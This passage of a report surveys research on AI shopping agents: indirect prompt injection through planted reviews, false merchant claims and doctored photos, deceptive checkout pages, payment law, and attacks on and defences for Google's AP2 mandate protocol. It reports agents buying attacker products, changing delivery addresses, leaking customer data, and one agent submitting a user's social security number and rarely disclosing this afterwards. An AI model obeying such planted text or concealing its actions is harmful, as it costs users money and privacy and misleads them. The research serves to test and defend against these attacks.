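| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 76.85% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser but by less than one point on BrowserUse. Testing the model alone would not have predicted either result.

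Indirect attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time on both agents, and disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19% of runs. But this success rate is an average of very different results. The next table pools the two agents, so each percentage covers 144 runs.

| Attacker's goal | Success with GPT-5 | Success with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent buy the attacker's chosen product | 90.3% | 63.9% |
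| Change the order, mainly the delivery address | 27.1% | 84.0% |
| Make the agent place extra orders | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Make the agent publish order, payment or personal data | 0.7% | 34.0% |

Agents using GPT-5 bought the attacker's product in 130 of 144 runs and disclosed data in one of 144. This may be because the disclosure attacks asked the agent to do something unusual for a shopping task, such as posting the user's address in a public product review, while buying a product was already part of its job. How well a model resists leaking data is therefore a poor guide to whether it will resist an unwanted purchase. GPT-5 agents bought the attacker's product more often than Gemini agents did, probably in part because the Gemini agents more often failed to complete the shopping task.

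In one of the two templates behind the 90% figure, though, the user had told the agent it could buy something else if the reviews recommended it. An agent that followed the planted review was obeying its user based on false information, and the judge could count the task as complete. The result therefore shows agents' readiness to trust reviews more than their readiness to disobey users.

Changing the delivery address is harder to excuse because no user had allowed it. With GPT-5, one of the two templates for this attack succeeded in 1 of 72 runs and the other in 38 of 72. Of those 38 successes, 32 were on BrowserUse.

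Wang and colleagues list extra-order attacks as harm to sellers, although the user pays as well. Their figures for these attacks probably understate the problem. In the template whose scoring rules they describe, an attack succeeded only if the agent placed exactly three separate orders, so two orders or a single order for three items counted as a failure. With Gemini, that template succeeded in 58% of runs but disrupted the user's task in 90%.

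### What makes a substitute succeed

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker's product resembles the one the user wanted. In a further test with one template, attacks succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when both products came from the same category. When the products came from different categories, the success rates fell to 31% and 28%. Alizadeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their simulated bank.

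The user's own wording also affects how often the attack succeeds. When the request allowed the agent to pay with saved details and described the purchase as urgent, the attack succeeded in 78% of runs. It succeeded in 66% without the permission to pay and in 61% without the urgency. People who delegate shopping will often want to include both in their request.

More competent agents may be more exposed. The attack on BrowserUse succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started from the shop's homepage and 97.2% of runs that started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to runs in which the agent got lost before it reached the text. An agent that gets lost less often will read more hostile reviews, so attacks could succeed more often as agents get better at shopping, unless the model also learns to distrust what it reads.

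An attacker may be able to steer an agent by altering a product photo, without adding text to the reviews. In one test, BrowserUse with GPT-5 had to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi. It picked the 15-pack in 10% of runs, but in 77% after the researchers added false bestseller badges to that pack's photo. When the pack also had a low star rating, the figure fell to 23%. Each condition had only 30 runs, but the badges' effect is far too large to be chance.

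StakeBench covers one shop and two models that are now old, and it tested no defences.

### Shops that add to the bill

A shop can also cheat the agent directly. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) altered a test shop while agents were using it. One test added a "mandatory" donation to the cart, and another raised the checkout total by 20%. Neither change came with an instruction to the agent. The other five tests used pop-ups, banners and altered links.

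Five agents each attempted 45 shopping tasks under each of the seven deceptions with each of two safety prompts, for 630 cases per agent. The first prompt only warned that websites may not be trustworthy. The second gave rules, such as checking before payment that the cart held only what the user had requested and that the total added up. The table shows how often the agent went ahead anyway, as a share of the runs that reached the altered cart or checkout.

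| Model | Donation, warning only | Donation, with rules | Inflated total, warning only | Inflated total, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 27% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 19% | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 26% | 100% | 83% |

With only the warning, every agent accepted both the donation and the inflated total every time. The rules helped a lot with the donation but very little with the total. These models can add up a short bill, so they probably never did the sum, even though the rules required it. GPT-5.1 caught the problem more often when the total was 50% too high or double the correct amount, but a dishonest shop would presumably choose the smaller increase.

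The rules also stopped many purchases. GPT-5.1 completed 53% of the tasks with the donation when it had only the warning, and 9% when it had the rules. The rules prescribed stopping, so the drop is not simply a failure. But in some runs GPT-5.1 removed the donation and finished the order, which is what most users would want.

Agents that resisted one deception did not necessarily resist another. GPT-5.1 almost never clicked on pop-ups, even when another model had tailored them to the user's request, but it followed an altered link every time with either prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on the tailored pop-ups in 100% of runs with the warning and 89% with the rules. An altered link could lead to a fake shop and a payment to the wrong party, although Shi and colleagues tested only whether the agent followed it. In *ScamWorld*, agents sometimes paid on fraudulent sites.

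Many agents also failed at the shopping tasks. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed at most 17% of them in any of the seven tests, so its checkout percentages may be based on few runs.

### Shops that favour some products

Real shops can usually steer an agent without lying, for example by putting sponsored products first or revealing a fee late. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still find the best product for the user when the shop would rather sell a different one. They built nine simulated marketplaces for goods and services such as groceries, lodging and freelance work. In each of 52 tasks, the user set firm requirements, such as a maximum price, and preferences, such as wanting the lightest laptop. Exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every preference.

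The agents did each task in two versions of the marketplace with the same products and prices. One version, E₀, had no steering. The other, E, used eight common commercial methods to favour a random set of products that never included the best one. The methods included sponsored placement, biased ranking, preselected extras, popularity claims and drip pricing, in which some of the cost appears only later. All prices and product facts were true, and the agent could find them before paying. If R is the share of runs in which the agent buys the best product, the harm done by steering is Δ = R(E₀) − R(E).

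Across five model families, R fell from 78.6% to 17.3%, a drop (Δ) of 61.3 percentage points. For the best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, R fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general shop, this model bought the best product every time when there was no steering. Used on its own, sponsored placement reduced that rate to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75.0% and drip pricing to 83.3%. Each of the other five methods, including preselected extras, reduced it by 10 percentage points or less.

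More reasoning helped a great deal in this shop, where GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.0% despite all eight methods, but not in a much larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. There, with the same high level of reasoning, the model bought the best product in 90.0% of runs without steering and in none of the 50 runs with steering. In all 50 steered runs, it stopped searching on the first page.

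Li and colleagues traced the failures to three habits:

- The agents stopped searching too soon. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the number of runs in which the agent looked at it rose from 45 of 60 to all 60. The number in which it bought the product rose from none to 48. Since most runs had included a look at the product anyway, its prominence must have affected how the agent judged it.
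- They invented priorities. When a user asked for a laptop with low weight and long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought whichever laptop it had seen that was best on the quality mentioned first.
- They paid before settling the facts. With drip pricing alone, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra made a worse purchase in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it bought the product whose full price appeared late.

The researchers then changed the software around the model. The model had to write down the user's requirements before browsing, and it gained a tool for checking, before it paid, that its search was complete and the facts were settled. In the large catalogue, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0% to 80.0%. Similar advice in the prompt raised it only to 13.3%, although the agent worked nearly as long. The changes also made runs in the general shop take 2.6 times as long.

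These results come from a stress test and don't estimate what happens in real shops, which may not use all eight methods at once. The scoring is also strict, because a laptop that meets every firm requirement but is slightly heavier than the best one counts as a failure, even though a user might be happy with it. No human shoppers took part, so the study can't show whether people would do better.

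CAVEAT makes it hard to treat unwanted purchases as purely a security problem, because even a perfect filter for injected instructions would have changed nothing in the shops it describes.

### A small test with a false discount

In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes how the security company F-Secure tested its own shopping agent on an imitation marketplace, where one coat had a hostile review offering a discount code on another website. The agent had the user's personal and card details in its memory and was told to buy a spring coat automatically. In 12 of 100 runs, it visited the other site and submitted the user's name, date of birth and social security number to get the code, and it almost never mentioned this afterwards.

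The experiment shows how an attacker can disguise a theft as a step in the user's task. Kankaala found that cruder injections, which told the agent to ignore its instructions, did not seem to work. But the experiment is weak evidence about shopping agents in general. Kankaala built the agent with a cheap Claude Haiku model and deliberately vague instructions, assuming that companies will take the same shortcuts. The test used one scenario, and even for this setup, 12 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%. The attack also caused a leak, not a purchase. The agent sometimes put too many items in the cart, but Kankaala does not link this to the review.

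### Who pays under US law

If an agent misreads its user's preferences and buys a more expensive product, the user may call the charge unauthorised while the bank calls it valid, as the trade publication PYMNTS points out. The law on such disputes predates shopping agents, and the outcome depends partly on the type of card.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if such a person,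 for example a family member or co-worker, goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

The regulation's wording does not fit AI agents well. A "person" is a human being or an organisation, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, and an agent is neither. If the agent is treated as the consumer's own tool, the consumer initiated the payment. If the company running the agent is treated as the person who initiated it, the rule about exceeded authority applies, because the consumer had given that company the card. The consumer bears the loss either way. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, likewise concludes that the law presumes such a transfer to be authorised, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended.

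A victim of prompt injection has a better argument, because a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or login through fraud. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* add that a consumer who was tricked into sharing account details has not "furnished" them. But the author of a planted review never obtains the card. They steer an agent to which the consumer willingly gave it, and the official interpretation doesn't address that case. The condition that the consumer receive no benefit from the transfer could matter as well. The bank can argue that the user got something for the money if the wrong coat arrives at their home, but not if an attacker diverted the parcel.

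Credit cards offer more protection. The consumer may dispute a purchase of goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even if the payment was authorised. A payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. If the payment was unauthorised and the consumer reports it properly, they typically lose at most $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

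### Who pays under EU law

Under Article 64 of the EU's current payment services directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The provider must generally refund an unauthorised payment. The payer can also consent to a series of payments in advance. When an agent does the buying, it is unclear whether a general permission to shop covers a particular purchase that the user never wanted. A user who approves a payment after reading the agent's false summary is in an even weaker position, because they consented in the agreed form. Chargeflow, a company that writes for online merchants, says that no US, EU or UK law in force settles whether the consumer has authorised the specific purchase or only the act of shopping.

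New EU rules are not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still has to hold its second reading, as Berryman (2026) notes in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Radiocor's *Ue*, so not before mid-2028. It targets scams such as spoofing, in which a fraudster poses as the customer's payment provider, but a hostile product review usually doesn't impersonate the provider.

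The compromise text behind that vote, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), uses "agents" to mean commercial agents, who negotiate or conclude purchases under an agreement with the buyer or the seller. Some payments made through them fall outside the regulation if the agent acts for only one side. A company that runs a shopping agent might try to qualify for this exclusion, but the passage only covers the regulation's scope and does not address whether a user consented to a purchase.

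According to Kahn, Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya told the June panel that liability was "wide open" and "being negotiated company to company". Another panellist expected merchants to bear the risk of fraud for now, as they already do for most online card payments. Whoever pays, a dispute will depend on what the user authorised. Mandates, which are digitally signed records of that authorisation, are meant to provide the evidence.

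## Do signed payment authorisations stop unwanted purchases?

A mandate can provide evidence in a dispute, but it also lets the companies that handle a payment refuse a purchase the user never authorised, if they check it before any money moves. Researchers have tested one such system in detail, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* accompanied the April 2026 release of version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away. The alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, is using AP2 and a Mastercard standard as the starting point for its own specifications for agent payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

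### Who takes part in a purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles, although one company can fill several of them:

- The shopping agent finds products, puts the order together and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the items and prices, and checks that the agent has permission to buy them.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and decides whether to release them for this order.
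- The merchant's payment processor checks that the released details belong to this order, then processes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves what the agent proposes.

AP2's designers expect the shopping agent to use a language model but forbid one in the trusted surface. The other three roles may use a model, but ordinary code has to do all the checking. Hostile text can therefore lead the agent to propose a bad purchase, but it can't make the credential provider's code skip a check. AP2 leaves the transfer of money to whatever payment system the user's card or account belongs to, as Eco explains in a guide to the protocol.

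### What the two mandates record

The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. The payment mandate shows the credential provider and the payment processor whom the agent may pay, how much, and with which card or account.

The merchant signs the order before anyone approves it. Both mandates then include a hash (a kind of checksum) of the signed order. If someone changes the order afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the check fails, so a thief who steals a signed payment mandate for a pair of shoes can't use it to buy a television.

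A closed mandate covers one finished order at one price, while an open mandate covers a future order and lists the conditions it must meet.

### When the user is present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps of a purchase in which the user approves the final order:

1. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, and the merchant signs the order.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the user has, and selects one.
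3. The agent writes the contents of both mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves them with, for example, a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card details.
5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the order it signed and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and the agent receives signed receipts.

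The signature in step 3 may come from the user's own key or, if the other parties trust the company that provides the agent, from that company. The company's signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's approval.

### When the user has left standing limits

A user may want shoes when their price drops below $100, or concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. For these purchases, the user approves open mandates on the trusted surface and leaves. Each mandate names the agent's key, so no other agent can use it. The designers recommend the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

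When the agent later finds something suitable, it signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the order against the conditions in the open checkout mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against the limits in the open payment mandate. A merchant who can't tell whether the order meets the user's conditions can ask the user to come back and confirm.

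AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on payments, including a price range, a total budget, allowed sellers and cards, a date range, and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. None of these limits covers the delivery address, which hostile reviews got agents to change in StakeBench. Any check on the address has to come from the checkout mandate.

### Bounding the damage

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. If hostile text leads an agent to choose a bad product, the protocol relies on limits set by the user to keep the worst financial harm "strictly bounded".

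Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120, and a suitable pair costs $95. The table shows what the payment check does with four possible orders, depending on whether the agent recorded the limit in the mandate.

| What the agent tries to buy | Total | Limit recorded | Limit field empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $95 pair | $95 | Passes | Passes |
| The $95 pair with a hidden $100 extra | $195 | Rejected | Passes |
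| The $95 pair with a hidden $20 extra | $115 | Passes | Passes |
| A $115 pair, after a false claim that the $95 pair has been discontinued | $115 | Passes | Passes |

Telling the agent about the limit isn't enough, because the credential provider's code checks the mandate, not the conversation. If the mandate's limit field is empty, the code has no limit to enforce. A user who is present could still notice $195 on the trusted surface and refuse, but the $115 pair would look fine to them because it appears at its normal price.

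With the limit recorded, a switch to a more expensive pair costs the user at most $120 − $95 = $25 extra. But the limit doesn't control what the user gets for the money. If the shoes are worthless, the user can lose up to $120, or up to the total budget if they have allowed repeated purchases.

Two details of version 0.2 could loosen the bound. The definition of the price range requires whole numbers of cents, so $120 is 12000, but the example beneath it gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example and read 12000 as dollars would enforce a limit of $12,000. The other detail is that only the agent is required to prevent duplicate orders, which is weak protection in a system that treats the agent as a potential attacker. The agent must not approve a second order under the same open mandate unless the first has failed, but the credential provider, the card network and the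 payment processor may choose whether to reject overlapping orders.

### The first tests

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested version 0.1 of the protocol with a shopping agent they built using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes in ten trials where a merchant's product description contained an instruction to rank the product first, and in ten trials without the instruction. The agent ranked the product first in all ten trials with the instruction and in none without it. In six of the trials with the instruction, the ranking clearly went against the user's preferences, such as their choice of brand.

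Even when a product ranked high, the user still had to pick it and approve the cart. Debi and colleagues didn't measure how often a user would have bought the promoted shoes. The result is more worrying for version 0.2, in which an agent can buy its own first choice while the user is away.

In another test, a dishonest user tried to talk the agent into revealing other customers' data. The agent exposed another user's data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. With so few trials, the true exposure rate could be from about 6% to 51%. Mandates can't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent looks up payment details before there is an order to sign.

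### Three attacks on version 0.2

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman published a much larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran AP2's own sample code unchanged, with 51 invented users. The users were honest, and the attacker controlled only the text a merchant returned about its products.

| What the merchant's text changed | Gemini model | Runs | Attack success rate |
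|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The contents of the cart | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Which product the agent recommended | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

In the first attack, the text instructed the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods as well as the user's. The agent got a label, such as a card's brand and last four digits, which is personal data but not enough to pay with. In the second attack, the text instructed the agent to add an item, raise a price or send the payment to someone else.

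In the third attack, the merchant made a false factual claim and gave no instruction. For example, it claimed that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The agent then reasoned from this claim and chose the more expensive product.

The three rates aren't directly comparable. Louck and colleagues reworded the first two attacks over three rounds to make them more effective. In the first round, the credential lookup succeeded 32% of the time and the cart attack 14%, so the published rates apply to an attacker who had time to practise on an undefended agent. The published rate for the false claim comes from a newer model. On the older model used for the other two attacks, the claim worked 23.3% of the time. They also scored the false claim by what the agent recommended, which again isn't a purchase.

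### Why a false claim is harder to resist than an order

Training has made some models less likely to follow instructions in outside text. When a merchant's text included an instruction to promote a product, recent Claude Opus models complied in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios. Two of xAI's Grok models complied in 52.2% and 58.9%.

That training offers less protection against a false claim, because a shopping agent has to accept most of what a shop tells it about sizes, prices and stock. Louck and colleagues tested the claim about a discontinued product on 17 Google models, and it succeeded at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. The more expensive Pro models, at 61.9% to 67.1%, were no safer than the small ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted the claim in 41.1% of runs.

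Claude Opus 5 accepted the shop's statement in 1.2% of runs. Otherwise, it declined to recommend an unfamiliar, expensive brand, checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third option. The low rate shows that a commercial model can treat a shop's statement as something to check.

A wider test of 27 models from six organisations, with 32 scenarios per model, gave similar results. The false claim succeeded in 71.8% of runs overall, but in none with Claude Opus 5 and in 3.1% with Moonshot's Kimi K3. It succeeded in 28.1% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from the same company as Opus 5. Sonnet had followed a direct instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios, or about 8%. This comparison is consistent with the overall result, but it is only suggestive because the two sets of scenarios differed.

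None of these tests included human shoppers, many of whom might also believe a shop that said it had replaced a product. An agent that accepts a plausible lie is making a different kind of error from one that obeys a stranger's command. But a user who delegates the shopping may see only the resulting order, and so lose the chance to doubt the claim that they would have had when shopping themselves.

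Louck and colleagues also tried the false claim on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the claim, it recommended the more expensive item in all 12 trials. It never did so when the page omitted the claim. Google's protection evidently worked on text from the user but not on text from the web, which is where a merchant's claims come from. The attack also succeeded in 11 of 13 trials on a more expensive version of the assistant. In one of the two refusals, the model correctly described the page as a test of its resistance to prompt injection.

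### Which attacks the limits would have stopped

AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one for users who are absent records a list of allowed sellers and a price limit. The one for users who are present, which Louck and colleagues attacked, records no limits, and the tests in AP2's developer kit confirm that an empty list produces no violations.

They treat the empty fields as a gap in the protection the designers promised. That is partly unfair, because in this mode the user is supposed to read and approve the finished order instead of relying on limits. But a user may approve the order without reading it, and a developer who builds on this sample starts without limits as a backup.

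To find out how much protection the limits give, Louck and colleagues ran AP2's own checks on the results of attacks that had succeeded on the 27 models.

| What the attack did | Successful attacks | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to a different seller | 634 | The list of allowed sellers rejected all of them |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A limit at the displayed price rejected all of them |
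| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The price limit accepted all of them |
| Moved the choice to a dearer product | 567 | A tight limit rejected all of them, but a generous budget did not |

This is the best evidence that signed limits can work. When an attack pushed an order outside a recorded limit, the check caught it every time, however persuasive the text was. But the check can't catch a bad purchase that stays within the limits. A tight limit helps, though a user who doesn't yet know what the right product costs can't easily set one. These figures also come from applying the checks after the attacks, and Louck and colleagues did not run the false claim against the working sample agent that records limits.

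### The agent also writes the limits

A recorded limit protects the user only if it matches what the user asked for. Under AP2, the shopping agent writes the contents of the mandate, even though the protocol's designers treat that agent as a potential attacker. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Mandate* how an attacker could exploit this.

In the demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 and will be away during the purchase. A second agent in the shopping system compares the proposed limits with the user's request, but someone has loosened its instructions so that it accepts differences the context seems to justify. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a seller to pay. The shopping agent copies these details into the open mandate, which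 now has a limit of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money.

The trusted surface describes the higher limit as a margin for the checkout. The checking agent has raised no warning, so the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and the purchase passes every signature check and stays within every recorded limit.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, warn the user if the mandate allows payment to anyone, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The user would have to enter that limit directly on the trusted surface, for instance by typing it into a box, because a figure passed on by the agent could already be wrong.

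The camera attack is one of five demonstrations, and it depends on many conditions, including the loosened instructions and the attacker's control of the price tool. Aviv and colleagues don't report how often it works. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. The attacks therefore show what could happen in a badly configured deployment, rather than what happens in any existing shop.

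The demonstrations cover eight of the 48 threats the study lists, all eight rated high-risk. Each rating is the average of two scores out of ten, one for technical severity and one for how much using agents worsens the problem, multiplied by 0.97 because nobody has seen the attacks outside tests. For hostile text that shapes an order before anyone signs it, the rating is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Eight outside raters scored 25 of the threats and agreed with the original risk level in 111 of 120 ratings. The method is therefore fairly repeatable, but it estimates how serious an attack would be without estimating how likely it is.

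Several other high-risk threats involve theft from the payment system more than a misled shopping agent. In one demonstration, a fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent and uses it to label the payment as low-risk, so the companies processing it skip an extra identity check. In another, a payment platform serves many shops without keeping their records separate, and one shop obtains payment tokens belonging to a rival's customers.

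Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner that looks for such weaknesses in an AP2 system. It found between 50% and 100% of the applicable threats in the four set-ups they tested, but each set-up had only two to six. In one set-up, it missed the type of hostile text that influences an order before it is signed.

### What A-VIP adds

Louck and colleagues propose an extra layer for AP2, called A-VIP, with a different control for each of their three attacks.

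A-VIP prevents the agent from looking up the wrong customer by not letting it choose the customer. In the sample code, the agent supplies an email address, and hostile text can get it to supply someone else's. Under A-VIP, the agent supplies only the current session number. The credential provider looks up who logged in to that session and returns a single-use token for one order at one merchant. The agent never handles the customer's identifier, so an attacker has nothing to replace. Louck and colleagues used an automatic checker to confirm that the design has these properties in a small model with three users and three merchants. They acknowledge that the provider could also prevent the leak more simply, by refusing requests for any account other than the one logged in. The token mainly adds protection against reuse.

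To detect altered carts, A-VIP compares the order with what the merchant displayed. It saves each product, price and currency when the agent first sees them. It later rejects the order if the merchant didn't display one of the items, a price has changed, the quantity is higher than the user asked for, or the total isn't the sum of the order's lines. The payment must also go to the merchant who displayed the product. These rules blocked all seven kinds of altered cart in the study, including one with an added item but an unchanged total, which had passed AP2's price limit.

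Louck and colleagues say these comparisons produce no false alarms because arithmetic doesn't depend on wording. As evidence, they report that A-VIP rejected none of 68 orders that matched their listings. Real shops could be harder, because tax, delivery and discounts often appear late, and A-VIP accepts them only as separate lines that the merchant displayed or the user authorised. Ordinary code must also save the listing before the model can alter it, since a misled agent could otherwise save the wrong one.

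All 68 of those orders were successful uses of the false claim, so the comparison can't stop the third attack. The agent bought a product that the merchant displayed, at the price the merchant asked. The false claim was in the description, and nothing in the signed order contradicts it. To detect it, the system would need to know whether the cheaper product was still available, and its only source for that is the merchant who lied.

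A-VIP can only flag such an order for the user. It finds the cheapest listed product that meets the user's stated requirements, and if the agent has chosen a more expensive one and the user set no spending limit, it prompts the user to confirm. This flagged all 68 orders. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests in which a user wanted a premium product and gave no budget. It interrupted none of the eight further requests in which the user gave a budget.

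Setting a budget can weaken A-VIP's protection, because A-VIP treats the whole budget as approved. In the shoe example, a user who records no limit is asked to confirm the $115 pair, but a user who records a limit of $120 is not. Louck and colleagues maintain that stating a budget leaves the protection intact, and in one passage they say that purchases under a generous budget go to the confirmation step. But under the rule as they define it, an attacker who stays within the budget avoids that step. The rule also misses a worthless product that is the cheapest match, and an unwanted accessory that the merchant sells as part of a single item.

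The table applies these rules to the shoe example. The hidden extras are items that the merchant did not display.

| Order | AP2 with a $120 limit | A-VIP, no limit | A-VIP with a $120 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 pair with a hidden $100 extra | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| $95 pair with a hidden $20 extra | Passes | Rejected | Rejected |
| $115 pair after a false claim | Passes | User must confirm | Passes |

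A-VIP also scans merchants' text for suspicious wording, but Louck and colleagues don't rely on this. When they had language models rewrite the hostile text, 79% of the cart instructions got past the scanner. The scanner also wrongly blocked 12% of 50 difficult but harmless texts.

Adding A-VIP would require both credential providers and payment processors to change their systems, and merchants would remain exposed until they replaced the old kind of lookup. The checks take only about 20 milliseconds per purchase and need no extra call to a language model.

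### Google's response

Louck and colleagues reported the credential lookup to Google's bug bounty programme. They say Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the repair depended on another fix. The attack still worked on the current sample code after the usual 90-day wait between a private report and publication.

The researchers reported the false-claim attack separately, and Google was still reviewing it when they published. A provider can correct a lookup that returns the wrong customer's data, but this report is harder to act on because AP2's designers already accept that a prompt-injected agent may choose badly. If Google decides that no repair is needed, the responsibility falls on whoever selects the model and sets the limits.

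### What other payment schemes bind

Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard standard developed with Google, is compatible with AP2. Google describes it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that a user has authorised. It links a payment to a record of permission, which can help settle a dispute, but Louck and colleagues point out that this proof comes after the purchase and doesn't prevent it.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, limits the payment by having the agent pass on a token that works at only one merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has the agent sign its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot.

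These schemes protect against different things, and a shop could combine them, but none of them would stop the $115 shoe purchase. The token would cover the price, the signature would correctly identify the agent, and the log would accurately record a decision based on false information.

### What the records can prove afterwards

If a purchase goes wrong, AP2's mandates and receipts can at least show what the user approved and what each company received. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. AP2 supplies part of that link, because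 the same hash appears in both mandates.

The AP2 protocol also doesn't decide who bears the loss, and its designers left out of scope the rules for resolving disputes and for keeping and retrieving evidence. A merchant could therefore follow the protocol and still have deleted its records by the time the user complains.

The evidence can also be used against the user. In the camera example, the user approved spending up to $80 with any seller, so the merchant can produce a valid authorisation for the inflated charge. Payment law already makes it hard for people to recover money when they approved a payment based on false information, and a signed mandate makes the approval easier to prove. To contest the charge, the user would need evidence of what the merchant told the agent before anyone signed, which the mandates may not contain.

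The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a purchase.

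## How much of this happens on the open web?

Nearly all the prompt injections described so far were researchers' own tests. Several groups have also searched live websites for hostile text aimed at AI systems. They found thousands of pages containing it, but most of the people who wrote it were trying to annoy AI systems, keep them away or get them to promote something. Only a few wanted data or money.

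### Two scans of the public web

The two broadest searches used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google, which published its search in April 2026, looked for phrases common in prompt injections, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was a real attempt, and then had people check the results. The model and human checks were necessary because most pages with such phrases are research papers, tutorials and security blogs about prompt injection.

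Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as invisible text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add context to summaries or to recommend their business over others. Others wanted to keep AI systems out, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages contained instructions to hand over data, but Google's example came from a site owner running an experiment. Google also found commands to delete the user's files, which it thought were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

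Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, and the malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 2,500 cases to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases. After reviewing 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) had any.

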